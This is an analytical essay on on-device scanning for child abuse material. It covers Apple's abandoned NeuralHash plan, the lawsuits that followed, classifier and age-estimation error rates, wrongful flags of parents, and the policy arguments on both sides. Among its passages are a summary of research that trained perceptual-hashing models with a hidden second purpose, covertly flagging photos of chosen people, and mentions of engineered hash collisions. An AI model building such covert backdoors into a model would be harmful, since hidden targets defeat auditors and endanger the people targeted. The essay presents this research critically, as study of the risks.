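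Apple planned to start with a threshold of about 30 matches. Below that, its servers couldn't have opened the inner layer, even if an employee or a court had wanted them to. Apple might still have worked out a user's match count from the number of outer layers that opened, so phones would have replaced some vouchers with dummies. The servers couldn't have distinguished the dummies from real matches until the account passed the threshold.

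Once it did, Apple could open the small versions of the matching photos, but not the vouchers for the others. Its servers would check those pictures with a second, independent perceptual hash, and then a person would review them. If the reviewer confirmed they were CSAM, Apple would close the account and report the user to NCMEC. The user could appeal.

Apple said this was more private than scanning photos on its servers. The system would have revealed less, but in 2021 Apple held the keys to its customers' iCloud photos and could open them anyway. The design would have made a bigger difference if Apple had later encrypted the photos end to end, because the vouchers could still have worked.

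### Why 30 matches?

Apple (2021) reports that NeuralHash produced three false matches when it compared 100 million lawful photographs with NCMEC's list, and none in a separate set of about 500,000 pornographic pictures of adults. To be cautious, Apple assumed that NeuralHash would wrongly match one photo in a million. It called this a margin of two orders of magnitude (a factor of 100), but one in a million is only about 33 times the measured rate.

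Take a user with 20,000 lawful photos. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, and the photos are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^20,000 ≈ 2%

Among a million such users, about 20,000 would have a false match, which would be far too many if one match were enough to open a voucher. The user should expect 20,000 × 0.000001 = 0.02 false matches on average, so the chance of 30 or more is roughly

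0.02^30 / 30! ≈ 4 × 10^−84

The chance of this is so small that it would almost never happen. Apple aimed to wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion, and a threshold of six would have met that target for this user. Apple set the threshold much higher, partly because it assumed that every library was bigger than the largest real one.

The threshold dealt with the kind of false alarms that had overwhelmed Amazon's scan of its training data. But it would also have missed small collections, so Apple would never have learned of a user with 20 known abuse images in iCloud.

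The calculation is weak because it assumes that the photos are independent. People take several shots of the same birthday cake, and NeuralHash is supposed to give near-identical pictures the same fingerprint, so if one falsely matches, the others probably will too. In an extreme case, the 20,000 photos might consist of 500 groups of 40 near-identical shots, with each group matching or not as a unit. One falsely matching group would then be enough to pass the threshold, and the chance of that is about 500 in a million, or one in 2,000.

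Few people's libraries look like that, and Apple could have counted near-identical shots as one, but subtler similarities are harder to deal with. Open Privacy, a Canadian research group, noted that outsiders knew almost nothing about Apple's test photos, and that NeuralHash might not work equally well on every kind of image. An average over 100 million photos could hide a much higher error rate for, say, one style of portrait. Somebody who takes thousands of such portraits would run a much higher risk than the formula suggests.

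False matches are not independent if someone creates them on purpose. Within weeks of the announcement, researchers extracted the NeuralHash algorithm from Apple's software and produced different pictures with the same fingerprint. In principle, someone could have used such pictures to try to get an innocent person reported.

Apple had included the second hash to reject deliberate false matches, and a reviewer would have seen that any remaining pictures weren't CSAM. The researchers' results therefore didn't show that innocent people's cases would have reached the police, but they did show that the one-in-a-trillion figure covered only accidental matches.

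### Why Apple gave up

In September 2021, after objections from privacy groups, security researchers and customers, Apple paused the plan and said it would take more time to improve it. It dropped the plan in December 2022. In a statement quoted by Cult of Mac, Apple said that children "can be protected without companies combing through personal data". That month it also introduced Advanced Data Protection, the optional setting that it later withdrew from Britain.

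Apple gave fuller reasons in August 2023, after Sarah Gardner, head of a new campaign group called the Heat Initiative, wrote to its chief executive. She asked Apple to detect, report and remove abuse images and videos in iCloud, and to give users a good way to report them. Apple (2023) replied that it had looked at scanning from virtually every angle and concluded that it couldn't scan without endangering users' security and privacy.

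Apple's first concern was that scanning everyone's stored data would give thieves new weaknesses to exploit. It pointed out that the number of data breaches worldwide had more than tripled between 2013 and 2021. This is a reasonable worry about scanning software in general, but the breach figures aren't evidence about the 2021 design. That design would have hidden ordinary photos from the matching system, and Apple didn't explain in its letter how a thief could have used it.

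Apple also feared that a tool for finding one kind of content would create demand to search for others, and that a system built for one government might lead other governments to ask for their own. It asked how users could be sure that nobody had reconfigured the tool to look for political activity or religious persecution. In 2021 Apple had answered that question with the rule about two organisations, outside audits of the list and a promise to refuse any request to add other material. By 2023 it evidently no longer thought those answers were enough. The rule and the audits did make secret changes harder, but the promise depended on Apple being able to refuse a government's demands.

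Apple's third reason was that innocent people get caught. It mentioned parents on other platforms who had got into trouble over ordinary pictures of their babies. This doesn't fit the abandoned plan very well, because a classifier flagged the two fathers' photos at Google, while NeuralHash only looked for copies of listed pictures.

Gardner mainly argued that Apple had already shown that privacy and child safety could coexist. She also said that detecting child abuse images respects the privacy of the survivors shown in them. This second point is a good reply to anyone who thinks privacy supports only Apple's side, because a victim has a stronger claim to keep a picture of her abuse private than a stranger has to store it. But it doesn't show that the system would have stayed limited to such pictures.

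### The lawsuits

Two women using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple in a federal court in California in December 2024. They said that people had shared and stored images of their childhood abuse on iCloud, and that Apple's failure to use any system for detecting known CSAM made its product defective. They proposed to represent 2,680 people and estimated the damages at $32.8 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised in 凤凰网's *躲过328亿美元天价赔偿* (2026).

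Judge Noël Wise dismissed the case on 13 July 2026 under Section 230, a 1996 law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs had argued that their complaint was about Apple's design choices, not its users' files. Wise replied that a tool for finding CSAM has to review users' files, and that choosing whether to use one is a decision about moderating content. In her view, it made no difference whether Apple knew that people used iCloud for CSAM.

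US law requires companies to report CSAM but not to look for it, so a company that never looks has little to report. Wise called the victims "collateral damage of our ineffective legal landscape" and said that lawmakers would have to require scanning if they wanted it. She acknowledged that millions of people would lose some privacy under such a law.

In *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, the law professor Goldman thinks Wise gave that drawback too little attention. He notes that her opinion mentions encryption only twice, although he considers it central to what Apple was doing. He adds that forcing Apple to scan private files would create a dangerous opening for criminals and governments.

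Wise dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't file it again (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material on iCloud*, 2026). They can appeal, and their lawyers said they were considering it. Goldman thinks the appeal court could rule for either side.

The ruling may leave room for a narrower complaint about reporting tools. In an earlier case against Twitter, a court had allowed claims about faulty tools for reporting CSAM, because a company can repair those without monitoring anyone's content. Amy and Jessica's case didn't concern Apple's reporting tools, so Wise didn't have to decide whether such a claim would succeed. Gardner had also asked for better reporting tools, which wouldn't require any scanning.

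West Virginia Attorney General JB McCuskey sued Apple in a state court on 19 February 2026, in what he called the first government lawsuit of its kind. "Preserving the privacy of child predators is absolutely inexcusable," he said. His complaint cites an internal Apple message that, according to Reuters' *West Virginia sues Apple over iCloud's alleged role* (2026), described iCloud as the "greatest platform for distributing child porn". The message is evidence that someone at Apple knew of the problem, but it doesn't measure how much CSAM iCloud held.

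West Virginia accuses Apple of negligence, creating a public nuisance and breaking consumer protection law, among other things. It also accuses Apple of building an "encryption shield" that protects offenders, according to State AG Report's *West Virginia Sues Apple over Alleged "Rotten" iCloud Practices*. Apple tried to move the case to federal court, arguing that its compliance with federal reporting rules entitled it to a hearing there. A federal judge sent the case back to state court in July, and Apple gave notice that it would appeal, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Federal judge rules that West Virginia's lawsuit against Apple will remain in state court*. Section 230 could be an obstacle for West Virginia too, though perhaps less of one for any claim based on Apple's own statements to customers.

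A win for the plaintiffs in either case wouldn't necessarily have led to scanning on phones. The California plaintiffs complained that Apple, unlike its competitors, hadn't used PhotoDNA. Those competitors run it on their own servers, and Apple could do the same except where customers have turned on Advanced Data Protection. To include those customers, a court or legislature would have to choose between scanning their devices and taking away the setting.

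### Would it have caught AI-generated images?

Apple's system would have caught an AI-generated abuse image only if the image was already on the list. Apple said NeuralHash was not trained on abuse images and couldn't identify new ones. It could only check whether two pictures were really the same. At the assumed error rate, a collection of 5,000 newly generated abuse images would have produced an average of 0.005 matches, the same as 5,000 holiday photos.

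Some of the precautions that protected innocent users would also have made the system worse at finding AI-generated material. Apple planned to update the list only with new versions of the operating system, so an image catalogued just after one update would have had to wait for the next. By then, people who can generate new pictures whenever they like may have switched to different ones. The rule that two organisations had to list an image could have caused further gaps, since countries don't all treat wholly synthetic images the same way and an image might appear on only one list. The system was also designed for photos, while AI-generated abuse material increasingly includes video.

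Apple's plan might still have led police to some of the people who train models on listed photographs of real victims. Someone who kept 30 or more of those photographs in iCloud Photos could have passed the threshold, and a search of their computer might have turned up the model and the new images. The plan would have missed people who stored their collections elsewhere, as well as a teenager who had made a fake nude of a classmate from an ordinary school photo.

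Apple would have needed a classifier to recognise AI-generated abuse images by their content. It put a classifier on its phones in 2021, but only for children's nudity warnings, where a mistake would cause an unnecessary warning and, at worst, a needless message to a parent.

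## Can a device recognise an abuse image that nobody has catalogued?

A newly generated abuse image isn't on any list of known images, so software on a phone would have to use a classifier to estimate what the picture shows. Matching software only has to recognise copies of images that a person has already judged illegal, but the first decision about a new image would rest on the classifier's estimate. EU lawmakers have disagreed for years about whether scanning should extend to new material.

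### Four judgements

Recognising CSAM can take up to four separate judgements: whether a picture shows nudity, whether it is sexual, whether the person looks under 18, and whether AI made it.

A system doesn't always need all four. On a child's phone, a filter that warns about any nude picture only has to recognise nudity, whether the picture shows an adult or a child, and whether it is a photograph or a fake. On an adult's phone, where most nude pictures are presumably legal, software looking for CSAM also has to judge sexual content and age.

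One common design combines a classifier for sexual content with an age estimator and flags a picture only if both give a positive result. If each is wrong on about 1% of lawful pictures, multiplying the two rates gives one false alarm in 10,000, but only for pictures that are neither sexual nor of a child, such as a picture of a sandwich. The rate is higher for the pictures people worry about, because one of the two tests is right to give a positive result. A photograph of a toddler in the bath does show a child, so only the sexual content classifier can prevent a false alarm. If a 20-year-old sends her boyfriend a nude picture, preventing one depends on the age estimate.

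### Nudity and sexual content

In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) ran three nudity classifiers on harmless photographs of people, so every flag was a mistake. The classifiers flagged between 0.4% and 2.1% of 11,628 pictures of everyday scenes, and between 0.6% and 7.5% of 11,106 pictures collected more loosely from the web. Two of the classifiers flagged a picture if it scored above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the third used a preset measure of similarity to a list of undisclosed concepts.

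The averages hide large differences between groups. These are the shares of harmless web pictures that each classifier flagged:

| People in the picture | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.2% | 18.5% | 5.5% |
| Men | 0.2% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Lighter skin | 0.7% | 8.4% | 5.2% |
| Darker skin | 0.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Aged 0–14 | 1.1% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Aged 15–29 | 0.9% | 12.3% | 6.8% |
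| Aged 30–64 | 0.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

Many of the wrongly flagged pictures of children showed babies who were naked or wearing only a nappy. Classifier C also misclassified pictures of sausages and doughnuts. The figures for children come from only 745 pictures and those for darker skin from about 1,000, so they are rough. Newer commercial classifiers may well do better, but a filter on parents' phones would still have to classify pictures of babies in nappies.

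Nudity is also a poor guide to illegality. Gutfeter, Gajewska and Pacut (2024) worked with Poland's hotline for illegal material to build a classifier for sexual content, described in *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse*. They tested it on 7,688 images from the hotline, about 64% of which were sexually explicit. More than 9% of the other images showed intimate body parts without any sexual context, such as children bathing or people on a nudist beach.

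The classifier correctly separated explicit from non-explicit pictures 90.2% of the time on a hard test, in which nearly half of the non-explicit images contained nudity or mild erotica. It had no adjustable threshold and chose the most probable of three categories. On a standard collection of everyday photographs it was right 99.2% of the time, though it had trained on other photographs from the same collection. An earlier version had mistakenly flagged people eating and close-ups of hands.

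Such a classifier should fit easily on a phone. Gutfeter and colleagues also tried an 83-megabyte model, less than half the size of the one they chose, and before any extra training it was only half a percentage point less accurate.

Classifiers also miss some sexual images. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* tested several on 36,000 synthetic images and found they missed between 4.1% and 36% of the nude and sexual content. The researchers were looking for weaknesses, so classifiers may miss less in ordinary use. Those tested included general-purpose models from OpenAI and Google, which are far larger than the models a phone would normally run.

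### How old does the person look?

Software estimates the age of small children well. *Facial Age Estimation for Age Fraud Detection in National ID Systems*, a 2026 study, reports an average error of nine months for children up to five. Teenagers' ages are much harder to estimate, and with teenagers a small error can change whether the software classes a picture as legal.

NIST, the American standards agency, tests age estimators on millions of official photographs. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024, updated August 2025) gives results for people aged 18 to 24. One of the better algorithms was wrong by 2.0 to 2.6 years on average, depending on the set of photographs. Another was wrong by 2.8 years on police mugshots and 10.5 years on visa photographs. Accuracy also varied with sex, region of birth and image quality. Singal (2026) notes in *NIST age estimation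 results show why the best algorithm depends* that the ranking of algorithms changes with the people, the pictures and the threshold.

With an average error of 2.5 years, the software would judge about a quarter of 20-year-olds to be under 18 and about a quarter of 16-year-olds to be 18 or over, assuming the errors form a bell curve centred on the true age.

The national ID study found that its model tended to overestimate the ages of people younger than about 30 to 40. That bias would spare some young adults from false alarms but make the software miss more teenagers.

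A system can allow for this by treating anyone who looks under 25 as a possible child. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that, in NIST's May 2026 results, the best algorithm on this test mistook 1.7% of people under 18 for over 25. So the system would miss few teenagers, but it would also flag a great many lawful pictures of people in their early twenties.

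A study of age checks in virtual reality gives an idea of how many adults software can misjudge when it is set to keep minors out. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) estimates age from pictures of the back of the hand. At its recommended threshold, the software accepted 6% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults and turned away 52% of adults. Averaging four pictures of the same person cut the 6% to zero but did not reduce the share of adults turned away. The study found no significant difference between skin tones.

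Some adults are at much higher risk of being mistaken for children. In *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025), one estimator put 15 of 51 pictures of people in their twenties with Down syndrome into the 10–19 age range. Adults with Down syndrome have as much right to a private sex life as anyone else, but a scanner with this flaw would keep treating their intimate pictures as possible child abuse.

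Official photographs mostly show people facing the camera, but abuse images rarely do. AI-generated people add another difficulty because they have no true age. The software can only estimate how old they look, and when a figure might be 16 or 20, there is no birth certificate to check.

### Photograph or fake?

A phone filter that only blocks abuse images may not need to distinguish photographs from AI-generated images, because it can treat both the same way. The distinction matters more once a report goes to the police, who have to decide whether a child is in danger.

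Kale and colleagues point out that offenders use AI to alter parts of existing abuse images, which can make it hard to tell whether a picture shows a child who is being abused now, a survivor who is already safe, or someone who has never been physically abused. They don't give an error rate for this judgement, and outside researchers can't easily measure one because there is no public set of abuse images.

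### Why outsiders can't check the figures

Researchers need CSAM to test a CSAM classifier properly, but most of them can't legally hold it. Kale and colleagues write that even the organisations that can hold it have no public benchmark for comparing their tools. Companies may sometimes train detectors on numerical summaries of the abuse images they find on their own services. So a company that sells or uses a classifier may have the best evidence about its accuracy, and outsiders have little choice but to trust the company's claims.

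The Polish study shows how awkward it is to test software on illegal images that researchers can't view. Gutfeter and colleagues sent their software to an isolated server at the hotline and got back totals. They could look at its mistakes on legal pictures but not on illegal ones, and they had to assume that some of the hotline's labels were wrong. Leu and colleagues didn't measure how many nude images their three classifiers missed, because they had no reliable set of such images and had ethical doubts about downloading one.

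Adult pornography is a poor substitute for abuse images as training data. When the Polish team trained its classifier only on pornography and everyday photographs, the classifier's accuracy on the hotline's images dropped from 89.6% to 71.0%. Its accuracy on pornography rose slightly, so a developer who tested it only on pornography would have thought it had improved.

Researchers can also get into trouble by accident. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes a mobile app developer who uploaded a widely used AI dataset to Google Drive without knowing that it contained CSAM. Google's scan correctly identified the material, and the company suspended his accounts. He couldn't get back into them for months, although he had reported the dataset to a child safety organisation.

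Independent testing is still possible. A hotline could run several companies' classifiers on the same secure server and publish the totals, including false alarms on family and medical photographs. Kale and colleagues want governments to fund public benchmarking of this kind. Until someone does it, the public can learn very little from a company's claim of 99% accuracy, especially if the company doesn't name the test set and the threshold.

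### A hundred images in ten million

Even a genuine 99% can lead to a flood of false alarms. Suppose a classifier detects a share t of the illegal images, wrongly flags a share f of the lawful ones, and scans a collection in which a share π is illegal. The share of its flags that are correct is

tπ / (tπ + f(1 − π))

If 100 out of 10 million images are illegal, a classifier that detects 99% of illegal images will find 99 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of lawful images, it will flag 99,999 of those, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

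A false-positive rate of 1% isn't unfairly high. It is close to the 0.8% that the Polish classifier managed on everyday photographs.

If f were a hundred times lower, at 0.01%, the classifier would still find 99 illegal images, but the false flags would drop to about 1,000. About 9% of all flags would then be correct. For half of them to be correct, f would have to be about 0.001%.

The result depends heavily on π, and nobody knows how common abuse images are on private phones. If 1,000 of the 10 million images were illegal instead of 100, about half the flags would be correct with f at 0.01%. The same formula explains why two in three flags from the child detector that Creţu and colleagues tested were wrong, even though roughly one picture in six contained a child.

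It also explains why a classifier can be very useful to the police but a bad way to search everybody. Suppose officers seize a suspect's computer with 10,000 pictures, 1,000 of them illegal. With t at 99% and f at 1%, the classifier flags 990 illegal pictures and 90 lawful ones, so 92% of its flags are correct. The software is no better than before, but the police already had a reason to search that computer, so a larger share of the pictures it checks are illegal.

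### Thresholds, repeated flags and reviewers

Raising the classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more abuse images. Suppose that lowering f to 0.01% reduces t from 99% to 70%. The classifier now raises about 1,000 false alarms instead of 99,999, but misses 30 of the 100 illegal images. That may be a worthwhile trade-off.

Another option is to act only after several flags on the same phone. Say the 10 million images belong to 10,000 people with 1,000 each, and f is 0.01%. If the errors are independent, about 950 people will have at least one false flag, 47 will have two or more, and one or two will have three or more.

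Apple relied on the same idea when it set its threshold at 30. The same weakness applies here and is probably worse, because a classifier gets certain kinds of picture wrong and people tend to take the same kind repeatedly. The parents of a toddler who is often undressed could take dozens of photographs in one summer that a classifier might wrongly flag. The rule also misses anyone with a single illegal image, such as a boy who makes one fake nude of a classmate and sends it round the school.

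A company can also have people check the flags. At an f of 1%, they would have to look at about 100,000 pictures to find 99 illegal ones, or about 1,100 at 0.01%. Reviewers will quickly dismiss pictures of doughnuts, but they will also see strangers' naked children and private sexual pictures, which people may have kept on their phones because they didn't want anyone else to see them.

Supporters of scanning reply that a false flag does not lead directly to an arrest. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), by the British security officials Levy and Robinson, says that several independent checks come before any referral to the police. It adds that Britain's National Crime Agency received 102,842 reports from NCMEC in 2021 and passed 20,038 to local forces. The checks therefore filter out many reports, but only after the picture has left the user's control.

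### A photograph for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his young son's penis was swollen and took photographs on his phone to track the problem. The phone backed them up to Google. His wife then called a nurse, who asked the family to send photographs for the doctor to see before a video appointment the next morning. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered.

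The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) recounts how Google disabled the father's account two days after he took the photographs. Google's classifier had flagged them, and a human moderator would then have checked them before Google reported him. The police obtained a warrant for everything in his account, including his searches, messages and location history, and concluded that no crime had occurred. Google still refused to restore the account, which held more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs. He also lost his phone number, because Google was his phone company.

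The same thing happened to a father in Houston who had photographed his son at a paediatrician's request. The police cleared him too, but he didn't get his account back either.

Human review should have caught the mistake but seems to have made it worse. Google said its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the San Francisco pictures. When they went through the rest of the account, they found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman and counted that against the father too. He didn't remember the video but thought it sounded like a morning with his wife and son. The digital rights group EFF objects that Google's staff had looked through his whole collection of photographs of family and friends.

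A more accurate classifier might not have helped. The reporter, who saw the pictures, thought flagging them was understandable because they were explicit photographs of a child's genitals. They were innocent because of who took them and why, and neither fact was visible in the pictures.

It is impossible to say how common such cases are. The newspaper found two, in a year when Google disabled over 270,000 accounts for child abuse material. People who go through this have good reason to keep quiet. The mistakes may not show up in official figures either, because the CyberTipline counted both boys among more than 4,260 "potential new child victims" in 2021.

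Both fathers' pictures were on Google's servers, but a classifier on a phone could make the same mistake. The harm to the family would depend on what the phone does next.

| Action | If the flag is wrong | If the flag is right |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The father dismisses a message | The sender can carry on |
| Block | The doctor has to get the picture some other way | The picture isn't sent, but nobody learns about the child |
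| Report | Strangers see the picture, and he may lose his account and face the police | Police may find the offender or the child |

An error rate that is tolerable for a warning can therefore be indefensible for a report. If a thousand of 10 million pictures set off false alarms, warnings would slightly annoy a thousand people, while reports would put a thousand families under suspicion. Blocking a picture falls somewhere in between, and would be worse for a parent who needed a doctor's answer about it that night.

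Campaigners for scanning accept that there is a trade-off between privacy and enforcement. Child Safety in Europe's *Balancing Cybersecurity, Privacy and Child Protection in detecting Child Sexual Abuse* calls classifiers crucial for finding unreported material. It says warning users and blocking material protect privacy better than reporting does, but leave fewer chances to prosecute offenders and protect victims. For adults' devices, it suggests a limited system that blocks or deters the sharing of CSAM.

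Sometimes even a correct flag shouldn't lead to a report. Levy and Robinson note that two teenagers who willingly exchange nude pictures are still exchanging illegal images, but that they need a very different response from an abuser. A classifier that analyses only the picture can't distinguish the two cases.

### Is a leaky barrier good enough?

Determined users can evade such detectors. Supporters reply that the detectors can still deter many offenders, and that some of the people they protect have no wish to evade them. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* gives the example of a child being groomed by an adult. The child is very unlikely to have tampered with the app, so a warning on the child's phone can work even if the adult has disabled detection on his own phone. The paper concedes that detection is weaker against offenders who share images with one another, but says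 there are ways to make evasion harder.

This is a good reply, because a teenager who would have sent a fake nude on impulse may give up if the phone blocks it. That would protect the girl in the picture, even though a skilled offender could have got around the block.

But if scanning is worthwhile because it deters casual users, so are safeguards in AI models, which also stop casual users more often than determined ones. The case for scanning starts from the premise that those safeguards are inadequate because skilled people can get round them, but the same objection applies to classifiers on phones. Unlike scanning, safeguards in the model don't require anyone to search a family's photographs.

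## Can scanning on the device be held to one purpose?

Phones already have software that sorts photographs by face or subject. Few people call this surveillance, because the sorting is for the owner's use and nobody else learns the result. Whether a scanner for abuse images amounts to surveillance depends on whom it checks, who learns the result, what it looks for and who can change that.

| Design | Whom it checks | What it looks for | Who learns the result | Who can change the target |
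|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Usually children, or people who turn it on | Nudity, or messages that resemble grooming | Only the user | The company that updates the phone or app |
| Local block | Everyone whose phone has the filter on | Nudity | Only the user | The same company |
| Upload prevention | Everyone who sends a file through the app | Known CSAM | Only the sender, whose file doesn't go | The app's developer and whoever keeps the list |
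| Report | Everyone who uses the app or phone | Known or new CSAM | A company, then perhaps the police | The developer and whoever keeps the list or trains the classifier |

A scanner that reports what it finds is surveillance by any ordinary definition, because someone else learns what was on the phone of a person nobody suspected. A scanner that only warns the user or blocks the material is not surveillance, as long as it works as described. But a software update could make it look for other material or send its results to someone, and a government might be able to order that update. Much of the dispute is about whether a harmless scanner would later be changed in these ways.

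### The case against scanning

The best-known case against scanning is *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021; published in the *Journal of Cybersecurity*, 2024), by fourteen computer scientists and security experts, several of whom had also opposed key escrow. They conclude that no design would give the police substantial benefits without unduly endangering law-abiding people. Their argument has four premises.

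Scanning on the device searches everyone without suspicion. Police normally need a reason to search someone, and searching costs money. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020. Abelson and colleagues see this expense as a protection because it forces police to choose their targets, whereas software can examine another million phones for almost nothing. Unlike a wiretap, a scanner can also examine photographs and notes that their owner never sends to anyone.

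This is true of scanners that report, but the paper goes too far in saying its analysis holds no matter whom the scanner notifies. If a phone warns a girl that someone has sent her a nude picture and alerts nobody else, the police learn nothing about her. Anderson (2022), one of the fourteen, later accepted something close to this in *Chat Control or Child Protection?*, writing that an abuse alarm on the device and under the user's control "might well be lawful". But the alarm has to stay private, because an alert to a parent could reveal that a child is gay, and one to a controlling partner could put someone in danger.

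The next premise is that someone could secretly change what the software looks for. A list of abuse images has to be secret, and the phone holds only the images' fingerprints, so users can't tell which images are on the list. Someone who controlled the list, bribed its staff or hacked their computers might add the fingerprint of a protest photograph. They might also alter a genuine abuse image to have the same fingerprint as the protest photograph, so that an inspector who looked at the altered image would see only CSAM.

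Attackers could also exploit the scanner itself. People can avoid a scanner in one app by switching to another, but a scanner in the operating system may have access to everything on the phone, and so may anyone who takes control of it. Attackers could get in through an update, as French and Dutch police did with Encrochat, a messaging app popular with drug dealers, by getting its update server to send out a doctored version. Copying the scanner's list of fingerprints of known abuse images to a billion phones could also expose the children in the pictures. One researcher turned PhotoDNA fingerprints back into small grey thumbnails in which a face could sometimes be recognisable.

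The last premise is that governments can compel companies to add targets. Once a company has built a scanner, only its own policy prevents it from adding a new target, and Apple has given way to governments before. It moved its Chinese customers' iCloud data to data centres controlled by a state-owned company, and removed a voting app linked to the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from its Russian store.

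### A hashing model with a hidden purpose

Researchers at Imperial College London tested whether a scanner could hide a second purpose. Modern perceptual hashes, including Apple's NeuralHash, are AI models that learn to give copies of a picture similar fingerprints. In *Deep perceptual hashing algorithms with hidden dual purpose* (2023), Jain, Creţu and colleagues trained ten such models to also give similar fingerprints to photographs of one chosen person, a different person for each model. They used about 100 photographs of each target. A phone running such a model would report new photographs of the target as copies of an abuse image if its list of fingerprints to match included a suitable entry.

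The typical model flagged 67% of new photographs of its target, compared with about 1% for an ordinary hashing model. It was just as good at finding copies of listed images and raised about as many false alarms on ordinary pictures, so routine tests would not have revealed that it could recognise a person. Each target needed only one list entry, which the researchers made by changing another picture so slightly that it looked almost the same. They used photographs of dogs in place of illegal images. A single model trained to recognise all ten people still flagged 51% of their photographs.

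The hidden function had weaknesses. Results varied a lot between targets, and in the typical case only about half the matches showed the right person. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers had fewer than 50 photographs to train on. They don't claim the function is undetectable, since an auditor who had photographs of the target and thought to test them would notice how often the system flagged them.

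The attacker must also be able to supply the hashing model, add an entry to the list and receive the flagged pictures. A government that required scanning and provided the software might manage all three, but a criminal who had only hacked the list could not. Upload prevention would be much less useful to such an attacker, because nobody receives the blocked pictures. The target would also find that photographs of themselves kept failing to send.

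### What the British officials propose

Levy and Robinson, the British security officials, object that critics judge scanning in isolation. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* divides online abuse into seven kinds, from teenagers willingly exchanging pictures to adults paying to watch live abuse, and argues that each needs a different combination of measures. To deal with grooming, for example, software on a child's phone could look for worrying language and warn the child, but not the adult, that a conversation was becoming dangerous. The child could then send recent messages to a moderator. An app could also leave chats between a child and a new contact unencrypted, so that the company could still check them on its servers. No single measure has to stop every offender, because others may stop those it misses.

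This is a good argument for warnings, since the child decides whether anyone else sees the messages. But the officials would also allow an app to turn a warning into a report without asking the user in some cases, such as when software rates it highly likely that a child is in imminent danger.

Anderson doubts that software can recognise grooming reliably. He says it is hard to get error rates much below 5–10% using only the text of messages. People in the EU send and receive about 10 billion messages a day, so even with an error rate of 0.001%, moderators would receive 100,000 of them a day. His calculation is a strong objection to automatic reports but a weaker one to warnings, although Levy and Robinson acknowledge that a child who gets too many false warnings will start to ignore them.

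The officials partly answer the other premises. The app's own developers would write and update the scanner, and the makers of operating systems and antivirus software already have more access to people's devices than a messaging app would. So scanning may not create a wholly new kind of security risk, though it still adds code that someone could attack.

Levy and Robinson know of no law that would let an oppressive foreign government force NCMEC or the IWF to add an image. They are more worried that a regulator with several responsibilities might legally but covertly use the list to look for terrorist images. This worry is sensible, and it applies to democracies too. Britain's secret order to Apple shows that a democratic government can make demands of a company without telling the company's customers.

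Levy and Robinson also cite a 2021 ECPAT survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, over 75% of whom thought detecting child abuse on a platform was at least as important as personal privacy. This is evidence of public support for detection, but not necessarily for a scanner on people's own phones.

### Is upload prevention like a virus check?

Upload prevention avoids some of the strongest objections to scanning. The IWF's *Preventing the upload of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in E2EE environments* (2025) explains that the app compares a file's fingerprint with a list of fingerprints of known CSAM before encrypting the file, and blocks the upload if it finds a match. The list can be on the phone, on a server that uses private set intersection, or split between the two. The IWF adds an image to the list only if it is criminal under British law and at least two people have reviewed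 it.

The IWF says that after Meta began encrypting Messenger by default, reports of CSAM fell by about 40%, or 6.9 million, in a year. Upload prevention wouldn't bring those reports back, because it blocks images without reporting them. It could stop old abuse images from spreading further but, like any system that relies on a list of known images, would miss newly generated ones.

Dan Sexton, technology chief at the charity IWF, calls upload prevention "proven to work" in its *Europe in ‘last chance saloon’* (2025). Hash matching has worked on servers, but for encrypted apps the IWF supports this claim mainly by comparing upload prevention with other checks, such as those for viruses and suspicious links. Anderson reports in *Bugs still considered harmful* that GCHQ and the Home Office have paid for five prototype scanning tools, which a project called Rephrain evaluated. A prototype is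 still far from deployment on WhatsApp, which has more than three billion users.

*Briefing on the fundamental differences between spam/malware filters and CSA detection* (2025), from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, calls such comparisons highly misleading. EDRi points out that no law requires virus and spam filters, that they report only to the user, and that experts can inspect the rules some of them use. WhatsApp's link check looks for characters that don't normally appear in genuine web addresses, so it runs entirely on the phone and needs no database.

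EDRi was criticising an EU proposal that would have had companies report matches to a new EU centre, so its objection about who learns the result doesn't apply to upload prevention, which is like a virus check in that respect. The comparison is much weaker on control. People want their antivirus software to find viruses and can usually turn it off, whereas someone trying to send a listed image doesn't want the app to find it, and users can't inspect the list.

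Levy and Robinson reply that antivirus and fraud tools sometimes incriminate the device's owner too, and that all users benefit if strangers can't send them abuse images. Both points are fair, but users still have no control over the list. Aranha and Melissaris (2025) argue that client-side scanning makes the secrecy of encrypted messages conditional. That is true even of upload prevention, because the app sends a picture only after it passes a test that the sender can't see.

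### Can anyone prove what is on the list?

Levy and Robinson think the problem of secret targets is fairly simple to fix. Child protection charities would agree on one list and publish a short code that represents it. The system would check pictures only against that version, and independent auditors would examine the images behind the list.

The code could come from a Merkle tree, which combines the entries in pairs until only one value is left. Suppose the list has four entries, 12, 45, 7 and 30, and the rule for combining a and b is to keep the last two digits of 3a + 7b:

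1. 12 and 45 give 351, which leaves 51.
2. 7 and 30 give 231, which leaves 31.
3. 51 and 31 give 370, which leaves 70.

The charities publish 70. If someone later changes the 7 to an 8, the second step leaves 34 and the final code becomes 91, so anyone can see that the list has changed. A rule this simple would be easy to cheat, but real systems use rules that make it practically impossible to find another list with the same code.

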